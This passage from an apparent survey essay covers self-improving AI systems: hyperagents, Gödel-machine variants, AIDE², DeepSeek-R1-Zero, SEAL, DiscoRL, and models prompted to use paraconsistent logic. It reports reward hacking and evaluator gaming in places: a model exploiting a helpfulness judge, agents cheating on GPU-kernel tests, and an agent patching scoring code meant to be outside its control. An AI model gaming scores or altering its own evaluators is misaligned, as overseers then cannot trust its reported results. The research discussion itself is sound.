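A hyperagent could in principle go further. Its harness is written in Python, which can express any computation, so the proposer could add a small theorem prover with an unusual logic and accept whatever it proved. The agent as a whole would then use a new rule of inference, even if the model itself did not reason by that rule. The additions that Zhang and colleagues single out are more ordinary: memory, tracking, checklists, error handling and prompt templates.

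### What the hyperagents could not edit

Zhang and colleagues list the editable and fixed parts in an appendix. A hyperagent could change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and how often it called the language model, but not the model itself, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of rounds. The researchers kept the evaluator fixed partly to prevent gaming of the kind seen in EURISKO's heuristic H59. They also point out that every real system has some fixed boundary, if only in its hardware.

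In the main experiments the rule for choosing parents was fixed as well. It favours agents with high scores and few children. The score first goes through a curve centred on m, the average of the three best scores in the archive:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − m)))

weight = s / (1 + number of working children)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and have three, one and no working children, respectively. Their chances are about 26%, 36% and 38%. The lowest-scoring agent is the most likely to be selected because it has no working children yet, so what its descendants can do is still unknown.

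In an additional experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents rewrite this rule, starting from purely random choice. In every run the agents soon produced a version of a well-known method, the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each agent's score, and the bonus shrinks as the agent has more children:

bonus = c × √(ln(total children + 1) / (own children + 1))

where c sets how much exploring is worth. The language model had very probably come across this method in its training data, so the agents were more likely recalling an idea than inventing one. They then elaborated on it, for example by exploring more when progress stalled.

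The average score on the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rules the hyperagents wrote, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was significant. Still, the hyperagents rewrote the rule that governed their search, and the search kept working. Every time EURISKO tried to rewrite its main loop, it introduced bugs.

Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues also counted rounds instead of computing time. An evolved agent could call the language model more often than the original did, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work on each task. The researchers describe self-accelerating improvement as a long-term aim that these results do not establish.

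### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

People have meanwhile found better rules for choosing parents. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, explain the one used by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor of the Darwin system. An agent's own score turns out to be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

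clade score = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade).

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks, but its descendants solve only 10 of 40. Agent B solves 4 of 10, and its descendants solve 24 of 40. A's clade score is 16/50, or 0.32, and B's is 28/50, or 0.56, so the system is more likely to produce its next version from B. The system adds some randomness to this choice because an agent with few results so far might be better than its score indicates.

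Unlike the scores in other test-based systems, a clade score takes account of the improvements that an agent leads to later, as the Gödel machine's proofs did. Iacob and colleagues cite a theorem that knowing these scores exactly would be enough to implement a Gödel machine, provided that the criterion of success never changes. The actual system can only estimate the scores from the descendants it has produced. The new rule is also an improvement made by the system's designers, and the agents cannot revise it.

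The proposer can also make better use of the archive. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare several of its own attempts, or study how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task. The method raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored 96.9% with the same harness. At least some of what these systems discover is therefore a way of working that other models can use.

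### AIDE²: an agent that improves research agents

Coding exercises are very different from the research that produces better AI. The company Weco AI tried to get closer to that research with AIDE², which improves agents that do machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run that started from a simple research agent. An outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of it, and the system tested each one on tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm. A rewrite replaced the best version so far only if it scored higher, which seven did. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

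Every version had the same dollar budget for each task, so the gains did not come from extra computing. The agents saw one set of scores while they worked, and the system judged them by another, hidden set. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which had not come up during the run.

The accepted changes included a new search method. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, while the final agent divides its effort among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on the leading solution. It also replaces the full history in its prompts with short summaries, which made the prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. The agent also acquired a rule meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the outside tests,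 they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

The paper's title uses the word "recursive", and each accepted version did become the code that the next round edited. But in the main run, the outer agent that proposed the edits stayed as Weco's engineers had built it. This made AIDE² less self-referential than a hyperagent, which also edits its own proposer.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent would make a better proposer. They used the best agent from the first half of the run as the proposer in three runs of 50 rounds, and the engineers' agent in another three. The final scores averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. They call the result inconclusive because the runs varied a lot and more of them would have cost too much. The improved agent could do the job, but there is no sign yet that it did it better, as it would need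 to for each improvement to make the next one easier.

One of the changes affected the evaluator. A hidden scoring script had a fault that made it crash on all test cases if a solution failed on one, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents the crash. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. They also found less cheating in a separate test on programs for graphics chips, where the share of cases in which an agent's apparent speed-up did not carry over to real use fell from 55% to 32%. But the patch presumably also raised the agent's own score, and it affected scoring machinery that was meant to be beyond the agent's control.

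### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: changing the evaluator on purpose

Iacob and colleagues deliberately let part of the evaluator change. Their system has agents that do a task, such as writing papers, and reviewers that grade the results. Both are programs built around language models, and both evolve.

The system divides its search into periods. Within each period, one frozen reviewer scores all the writers while new reviewers compete to replace it. At the end of the period, the system compares the reviewers on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. If a challenger does better than the current reviewer, it replaces that reviewer. The system then erases the old reviewer's scores, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

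The fixed examples limit how far the reviewers can drift. Let Q be a reviewer's true score on them, and suppose that every estimate of Q is off by at most η. Then

Q(new reviewer) ≥ Q(old reviewer) − 2η.

At worst, the estimate is η too high for the new reviewer and η too low for the old one. For instance, if the estimates are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a new reviewer can be at most 4 points worse than the one it replaces.

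On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that already has tests, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of new tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. For paper writing, where no such tests exist, the share of papers accepted by a separate panel of AI judges rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, though this is weak evidence of what human experts would think of the papers. Iacob and colleagues also found that reviewers could be too lenient with machine-written work. They collected papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This eventually produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and machine work.

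The system replaces its reviewer with one it produced, but the labelled examples used to choose between reviewers stay fixed, as does the code that runs the comparison. The people who labelled the examples set the standard, and the researchers decided when leniency counted as a fault. Since the reviewers try to match that standard, a better reviewer applies it more accurately but doesn't change it.

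Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) centre *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, on this distinction. They separate systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator from those that also change their own criteria, with no fixed external check on the changes. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of the first kind. By their definition, so is the Red Queen system, because it always returns to the same examples.

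### How far a frozen model can go

A harness can only use abilities that the model has. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), one frozen model played text-based games, rewrote its harness between attempts, and also rewrote its strategy for rewriting the harness. A fixed program controlled this last step, so the system had a fixed top level, which *Hyperagents* had tried to avoid. The model's progress rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, a game about following instructions, and by 15.0 on the harder MiniHack. Rewriting the harness made no difference on NetHack, which was so difficult for the model from the start that it rarely did well enough to show which changes were helping.

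Zhou also cites other researchers' findings that evolved harnesses can fit their practice tasks too closely, and may do no better than the original agent when that agent is given more computing time. This objection applies less to AIDE² than to *Hyperagents*, because AIDE² uses fixed budgets and outside benchmarks.

When the model is frozen, every change the system makes is in readable code, so researchers can see what it revised by comparing two versions line by line. Srikanth and colleagues admit, though, that their final agent is complex and that they don't know which of its parts matter. If the model's weights also change, researchers can no longer find every revision by reading the code.

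### Is a laboratory one self-revising system?

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, though people still had to choose which problems mattered. If we count the staff, models and computers as one system, that system does revise itself, because it proposes changes, judges them, and ends up with models that may reason differently. But by that definition, so does a university department that adopts a new statistical method, even without AI. If we count only Claude, the case is much weaker, because the model that writes the code keeps its own weights. The result is a different model, which people decide to train and release. A rise in Claude's share of the code would not settle the question, and it would matter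 more if models took over the decision about which changes to keep.

The coding agents changed their prompts, tools, memory and search methods, and hyperagents also changed the part of themselves that proposed further changes. The systems could not change the weights of their language models or, by design, the tasks and labelled examples used to calculate their scores. Language models proposed the changes, and the scores determined which versions the systems built on.

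## Neural networks whose training changes how they learn or reason

Researchers can read the code that a hyperagent changes, but a neural network usually stores no written rules for reasoning. A habit such as checking its arithmetic depends on many of its weights, which often number in the billions. When training adjusts the weights, it can also change how the network reasons, although nobody has written down the old procedure or the new one.

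Training avoids the problem that Lewis Carroll's Tortoise illustrates, because it changes a network's dispositions directly. That makes it more like Nava's pill than like a lesson, so it isn't adoption. But researchers have to infer what has changed from the network's behaviour, and several different changes can produce the same behaviour.

A network can give better answers without having changed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that improve by changing their own state from systems that spend more computation on a question. A model that runs for longer on a hard problem has the same weights afterwards, whereas training makes a lasting change to them.

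### Rewarding right answers

The best-known example of a model that learned to reason differently through training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. They trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make similar outputs more likely.

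The training problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the answer. The model was prompted to write out its reasoning before answering. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself or gave the model worked examples to imitate.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

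relative score = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose there are only four answers, all in the right format, and one is correct. Their rewards for correctness are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct answer's relative score is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the correct answer and less likely to write the other three. The adjustment applies to every token in an answer, so if the model caught a mistake halfway through the correct one, it also becomes more likely to do that again.

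A correct answer scores higher when a smaller share of the answers are correct. If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones score 1 each, but a single correct answer among 16 scores about 3.87. If all the answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

The program also limits how much the model can change, by capping the benefit of changing an answer's probability in one update and penalising the model for differing from an earlier version of itself. Guo and colleagues replaced that earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over 10,400 steps.

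The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in another mathematics benchmark rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers grew longer, often to thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work more and to try other approaches when one failed. In one example, an intermediate version of the model, solving an equation with nested square roots, squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-power equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back to the start.

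Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. Some of that increase could reflect longer answers. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues see this as a distinct stage in the model's development. However, they also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which gave the model more room to reconsider its answers, so the timing may partly reflect the longer limit.

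Checking and backtracking are heuristics. Training may also have changed which steps the model treats as valid, but its scores can't show this, because a model that makes fewer invalid steps could score as well as one that catches more of them afterwards.

Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the evaluator simple. They avoided using a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because models tend to exploit such judges. They saw this happen when they trained the later DeepSeek-R1 using a network that scored how helpful its answers were. The helpfulness score rose while the model's performance on programming problems fell, much as EURISKO's H59 gained Worth without doing useful work.

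### New procedures or more frequent old ones?

Guo and colleagues say that R1-Zero developed its new habits by itself. Other researchers argue that the base model could already reason in these ways and that training only made it do so more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and trained models many attempts at each problem.

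If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each, the trained model averages 40% and the base model 11%. But with 128 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model still never solves.

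Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that one model with seven billion weights solved as its training continued.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
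|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After training, the model was over four times as likely to solve a training problem at the first attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell slightly. This is good evidence that training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. The evidence that training narrows the range is weaker, because one of the six training methods Yue and colleagues compared, Reinforce++, left the model slightly better than the base model even with 256 attempts.

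On the 2024 mathematics examination, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of simpler word problems, the base model had correctly answered 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is much less likely to work because a solution has to pass every test.

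Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's answers. They measured this by perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token)),

where P(token) is the probability that the base model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and lower values mean that the base model finds the answer more predictable. The trained model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the answers the base model was most inclined to write itself.

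This test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a few decisive steps. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity is about 1.11. If five tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to about 1.15, yet the base model would make all five choices less than once in a million billion attempts. The many-attempt tests are more convincing because they show the base model solving the problems.

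Self-checking also seems to come before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues cite 2025 studies by groups led by Liu, Zhao and Shah that traced it to base models, and give their own example. A base model had to work out how many residents of a town owned all four of certain items. It got a negative number, wrote that the number of residents can't be negative, and started again. Its second attempt led to an equation that couldn't be true, and its third gave the correct answer, 73. The researchers picked this response by hand from 2,048 samples, so it shows that the model could backtrack without reinforcement learning, but not how often it did.

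Guo and colleagues partly agree. They report that their base model's training text included much mathematics and code, with many examples of written reasoning, and web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. They think this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

The formula for relative scores suggests why it might be hard for a model to learn something completely new. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, there is only about a 0.16% chance that at least one of its 16 answers will be right. Yue and colleagues contrast this with the board game Go, which programs have learned from scratch by playing. Language allows vastly more possibilities than Go, and an answer far from what the base model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

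A model can learn new procedures from another model. When researchers trained a small model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, it solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. Its weights could evidently support procedures that it had rarely or never used before, but DeepSeek-R1 supplied those procedures.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that reinforcement learning may need longer training. Their 450-step run used about 460,000 answers, while R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million, and R1-Zero hardly ever wrote "wait" in its first 4,000 steps. R1-Zero is also far larger, with 671 billion weights, while the models Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion. A model they trained with 32 answers per question instead of 8 did slightly better when allowed many attempts per question, but the base model still overtook it. They leave open whether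 much more training would reverse the result.

Longer training could also produce new solutions from familiar steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the base model takes each one correctly half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 12% of the time. The base model could already take each step, but it completed all 20 so rarely that a thousand samples would almost certainly not include a success. A model might reach this point by practising on easier problems first, since those provide rewards when the hard ones don't.

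The dispute was still open in 2026. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. A curriculum here is a planned order of training problems, usually from easy to hard. For fairly short training of small and medium-sized models, the evidence favours the view that training mostly makes models use their existing procedures more often. That evidence doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

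Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A person who checks one calculation in a thousand and then learns to check all of them has learned no new operation, but her way of working has changed. R1-Zero's way of working also changed, whichever side is right about the base model. However, R1-Zero only wrote the answers. A training program that it couldn't alter determined which to reinforce and calculated the new weights, so R1-Zero did not propose the change itself.

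### A model that writes its own training material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a system in which a language model helps train itself. The model writes the examples for its next weight update and sometimes chooses the training settings. They compare it to a student who rewrites her lecture notes before an exam because she learns better from her own version.

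A "self-edit" is the model's instructions for an update. In one experiment, the model read a passage and listed things that followed from it. For instance, if a passage says a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, the model might write that construction began in 1924. After training on these statements, the model answered questions about the passage without being able to see it.

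SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop carries out a self-edit:

1. The model reads the new material and writes a self-edit.
2. A training program updates a copy of the model as the self-edit specifies.
3. The updated copy answers test questions.

The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. In the simplest version, a self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the updated copy does better than the original, and 0 otherwise. The system then trains the original model to write more self-edits like the successful ones. For the passages, it rewards only the best self-edit in each group. The system uses the updated copies only to test self-edits, and the model keeps a greater tendency to write useful ones from one round of the outer loop to the next.

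Teaching the model a fact in the inner loop, such as when construction of a bridge began, is similar to belief updating, although the belief is now in the weights. The outer loop changes how the model prepares material to learn from. Notes that help one version of the model learn may not help the next, so Zweiger and colleagues tested self-edits on the current version and didn't reuse rewards from earlier ones.

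After this training, the model's score on questions about passages it couldn't see rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Its self-edits also worked better than training material written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so it had learned to write material that suited it.

In a second experiment, the model chose settings for its own training. It had to solve visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a few examples show how to transform one grid of coloured squares into another. For each puzzle it could create more examples by rotating, flipping or resizing the grids. It also chose how large each weight change should be, how many times to go through the examples, and which tokens to learn from.

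On new puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it had learned to write them. Without any weight updates, it solved none. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so these percentages are 29 and 8 successes out of 40. The researchers had also selected puzzles that this small model could solve with suitable settings, and the best settings designed by people still did better.

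Repeated self-edits cause catastrophic forgetting, a long-standing problem in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. An update that teaches the model about bridges can alter weights it needs to recall what it learned earlier about volcanoes. SEAL's reward depends only on questions about the new material, so a self-edit could earn the full reward while damaging much of what the model knew. Adding questions about earlier passages to the test would discourage this, but each trial would require more computation, and someone would still have to decide which knowledge to protect.

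SEAL proposes changes to itself, but only of certain kinds. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that modifies the system. In practice, SEAL's self-edits contain only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure turns them into new weights. The model can't rewrite that procedure, the test questions or the rule for rewarding self-edits.

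The method also hardly depends on the same model both writing the edits and learning from them. Zweiger and colleagues note that a separate teacher model could write the edits and be rewarded when its student improves. The student would then change in the same kinds of ways without having proposed any of the changes.

### A learning rule that was itself learned

R1-Zero and SEAL learned by formulas that people had written. Ren and colleagues distinguish this kind of

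 learning, in which the algorithm stays fixed, from self-improvement. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program got better with practice but kept the same learning algorithm throughout, so they count it as an advanced learning system and not a self-improving one. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to go further by letting training change the learning algorithm itself.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a value estimate, V, which predicts how much reward is still to come. A standard way to improve it is

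new V(now) = V(now) + α × [reward + V(next) − V(now)],

where α sets how large the correction is. Suppose a program playing a game expects 5 more points. It makes a move, gains 1 point, and now expects 6 more. Its earlier estimate therefore looks 2 points too low, and if α is 0.1, the program raises it to 5.2. People chose both parts of this method: that the program should predict future reward, and how it should learn from its errors.

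*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that worked out a learning rule, including both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The system found its own alternative to value estimates. Although it developed the rule only in very simple environments, agents that used the rule also learned to play Atari video games with some success.

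A larger project at Google DeepMind went further with a system called DiscoRL, described in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Its agents are neural networks that play games, and a second network, the "meta-network", determines how they learn from what happens. Each agent outputs a probability for every action it might take, along with extra predictions that initially have no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes in these outputs and the agent's rewards. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), it outputs targets for the action probabilities, as well as value predictions and some additional internal states. The system then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

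The meta-network starts with random weights, so its guidance is useless at first. To improve it, the researchers ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all learning from the same meta-network. They measured the agents' performance and used it to calculate a "meta-gradient", which indicates how to change the meta-network so that agents learning from it perform better.

Suppose an agent has a single weight w, currently 0, and its performance is −(w − 10)², which is highest when w is 10. The learning rule adds η times the slope of the performance curve to w. The slope at 0 is 20, so if η is 0.1, w moves to 2. The slope there is still 16, so a slightly larger η would have brought w closer to 10. The meta-gradient is the product of the two slopes, 16 × 20 = 320, and because it is positive, the outer procedure increases η. When η reaches 0.5, w gets to 10 in one step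 and the meta-gradient is zero. DiscoRL does the same sort of calculation for all the weights of the meta-network, over many updates.

The researchers first discovered a rule called Disco57 by training on 57 Atari games. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a much smaller scale, discovering the best version took about 600 million steps of play per game, or 34.2 billion in all. The researchers discovered a second rule, Disco103, using those games and two other collections of environments.

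The researchers tested the rules by using them to train new agents in environments not used to discover them, including the adventure game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best hand-designed rules on several difficult benchmarks, so it had not merely memorised Atari. It also worked for agents much larger than those used to find it, and it improved when the researchers added more varied environments.

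Some of the agents' extra predictions had also come to signal large upcoming rewards, and others how evenly an agent would soon spread its choices among the available actions. Nobody had programmed the system to predict these quantities. DiscoRL changed what an agent predicts and how it learns from the result, which is a deeper change than R1-Zero's. R1-Zero's training changed how it solved problems but not its learning rule.

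But no agent revised its own learning rule. An outer procedure written by people changed the meta-network, using the agents' experience as evidence. That procedure, the measure of performance and the choice of environments all stayed fixed. After the search, the researchers also froze the meta-network, so a new agent learns by a rule that it can't change.

The researchers could train another network to replace the outer procedure, but that network would need a training procedure too. *Hyperagents* dealt with the same regress by putting the proposer inside the code that it edits, and a neural network can be designed in a similar way. Ren and colleagues describe a 1993 design by Schmidhuber in which a network receives its errors or rewards as inputs and learns to modify its own weights, including those that control the modifications. Later versions have learned their own methods of continual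 learning. Such a network can both propose and undergo a change in how it learns, though its designers still decide how its outputs alter its weights.

A network that changes itself in this way may also make itself worse. In the mid-1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed a safeguard called the success-story algorithm. The system can propose any change to itself, but the algorithm records the changes and applies a fixed rule that undoes recent ones unless the system has been earning reward faster since it made them.

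Training changed the networks' weights, which changed how R1-Zero solved problems, how SEAL prepared material for its own updates, and how DiscoRL learned from rewards. None of the three could change the outer training procedure or how it was scored. SEAL proposed the data and settings for its own updates, while in R1-Zero and DiscoRL a training program calculated every change from the networks' answers or actions.

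## Language models told to reason by a different logic

Training a network takes a lot of data and computing power, but anyone can change how a language model answers by typing an instruction. Suppose a user tells a model to reason from now on by a logic in which a statement can be both true and false. The reply will probably be yes, and the next answers may fit the new logic, although the model's weights stay the same. Whether the instruction has changed the model's rules of inference depends partly on whether the model had such rules before.

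### Does a language model have a logic?

Unlike a theorem prover, whose code contains its rules of inference, a language model has no rules such as modus ponens written into its weights by hand. It might still have a logic in the sense that its judgments about arguments consistently fit one set of rules and not another.

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested this with syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion about classes of things from two premises. Traditional and modern logic disagree about some of them, such as this one:

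- All hairy animals are mammals.
- All unicorns are hairy animals.
- So some unicorns are mammals.

In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, the argument is valid because a statement about all unicorns implies that some exist. In modern logic, the second premise means only that if anything is a unicorn, it is a hairy animal. That can be true even if no unicorns exist, so the conclusion doesn't follow. For the same reason, nine of the 24 forms of syllogism that are valid in traditional logic are invalid in modern logic.

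The researchers gave models 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese, half of them about things that don't exist. They asked the models to consider whether the classes were empty and then judge whether the conclusion followed. A strictly traditional reasoner would accept every argument, while a modern one would accept 15 of every 24, or 62.5%. GPT-5 matched modern logic on every syllogism. GPT-4o accepted between 93% and 96%, depending on the language and subject, so its answers were mostly traditional. Gemini 3 Pro was less consistent, accepting 63% of the English arguments about things that exist and 98% of those about things that don't. This is odd because traditional logic assumes that the subject exists, which is false in the latter cases.

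GPT-5 therefore has a logic for syllogisms in this limited sense, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's tendencies fit different logics depending on the subject. Reasoning at length can also change how many arguments a model accepts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 85% of the English arguments about existing things when it answered directly, but 65% in its thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning first. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step had a weaker effect.

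Some philosophers would say that inference requires more than a pattern of answers. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses Boghossian's view that someone who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it. It also discusses a less demanding kind of inference, in which a rule built into a system's architecture leads from premises to conclusion because of their form, not their content. Even this kind of inference requires more than a disposition to reach the conclusion.

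Language models often fail to separate an argument's form from its content. The argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that models judged syllogisms more accurately when the conclusions were plausible, according to *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025). *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later research that found similar effects for a range of rules in propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "or" and "if". People make these mistakes too. A model could have a formal rule that plausibility sometimes overrides, but a few correct answers about plausible arguments are poor evidence that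 it has one.

### How an instruction changes the answers

At each step, a language model calculates

P(next token | text so far, weights).

An instruction changes a language model's input text but not its weights. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and as these pass through its layers, the weights determine how much each token affects the ones after it. If the prompt begins with "Here, + means minus", the "+" in "5 + 3 =" ends up with different numbers than it otherwise would, and "2" can become a more probable answer than "8".

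The instruction works like the notice in Turing's example. Tommy follows the notice because he already has the habit of obeying notices. Training gave the model a similar habit, so it can often apply a rule it has just been given, which Kripke's Harry could not do.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) describes this process as extrapolation from the training data in a direction set by the prompt. Its evidence includes the drop in models' scores when a familiar task changes slightly, such as from base-10 to base-9 arithmetic. If this is right, models should follow an instruction to use a new logic least reliably where that logic departs from what is common in their training data.

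### An example from the Logic of Paradox

The Logic of Paradox (LP) gives every statement one of three values: true, false, or both. Such a logic can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe that any contradictions are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the example of a computer that draws conclusions from a large store of information, some of it inconsistent.

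Suppose a hospital's records state that a patient is allergic to penicillin and, because of a typing error, also that he is not. Let P be "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and Q be "the patient has a broken leg". In classical logic, the records prove Q:

1. P, from one record.
2. So P or Q, because P is enough to make this true.
3. Not P, from the other record.
4. So Q.

Since Q could be any statement, one typing error lets the computer prove everything. To prevent this, a logic must block either the step to line 2 or the step to line 4. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) notes that logicians tend to block the step to line 4, and LP does too.

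In LP, "not" exchanges true and false but leaves "both" as it is. "P or Q" takes the higher of its two values, where true is highest and false is lowest. An argument is valid if, whenever every premise is true or both, the conclusion is also true or both. To find out whether "P or Q" and "not P" yield Q, we therefore only need to check the cases in which Q is false:

| P | Q | P or Q | not P |
|---|---|---|---|
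| true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | true |
| both | false | both | both |

Classical logic allows only the top two rows, and one premise is false in each. In the bottom row, each premise has the value "both", which counts as true in LP, but Q is false, so Q does not follow.

A model told to use LP can probably reproduce this table and explain it, since its training data likely includes textbook accounts of LP. It could still draw the forbidden conclusion halfway through a long argument, where nothing draws attention to the step. The step is harmless unless P is both true and false, so the mistake could go unnoticed most of the time.

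One could test this by giving the model long lists of records that contain a few contradictions and asking whether certain conclusions follow. Some conclusions would follow in classical logic but not in LP, because every derivation of them uses the forbidden step. Others would follow in both. A model that really used LP would accept only the second kind, however long the list. A model that had only become more cautious would also reject some of the second kind, and one that reverted to classical logic would accept more of the first kind as the lists grew. Running the same problems without the instruction would show how much the instruction changed the model's answers.

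A program could mark the answers by checking every combination of truth values, of which there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, for ten basic statements. The test has to ask about arguments, however, because LP and classical logic agree on which statements are logical truths. A model could answer every question about logical truths correctly while still using classical logic.

Nobody seems to have published a test of language models told to reason by a different logic, and there is little direct evidence on how well they follow non-classical logics. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, 2025) combines a language model with a logic that tolerates contradictions, but a separate program does the reasoning. The model only judges whether it can verify or refute each basic statement. *THEIA* (2026) describes a network that learned a logic with a third truth value,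 "unknown", through training rather than instruction.

### Invented rules and familiar symbols

The closest evidence comes from experiments with invented rules. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave five models the truth tables of unfamiliar logical operators and asked them to work out chains of up to ten steps. For example, "A TARN B" is true only when A and B are both false. The researchers also used the new name ZENT for the familiar "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true.

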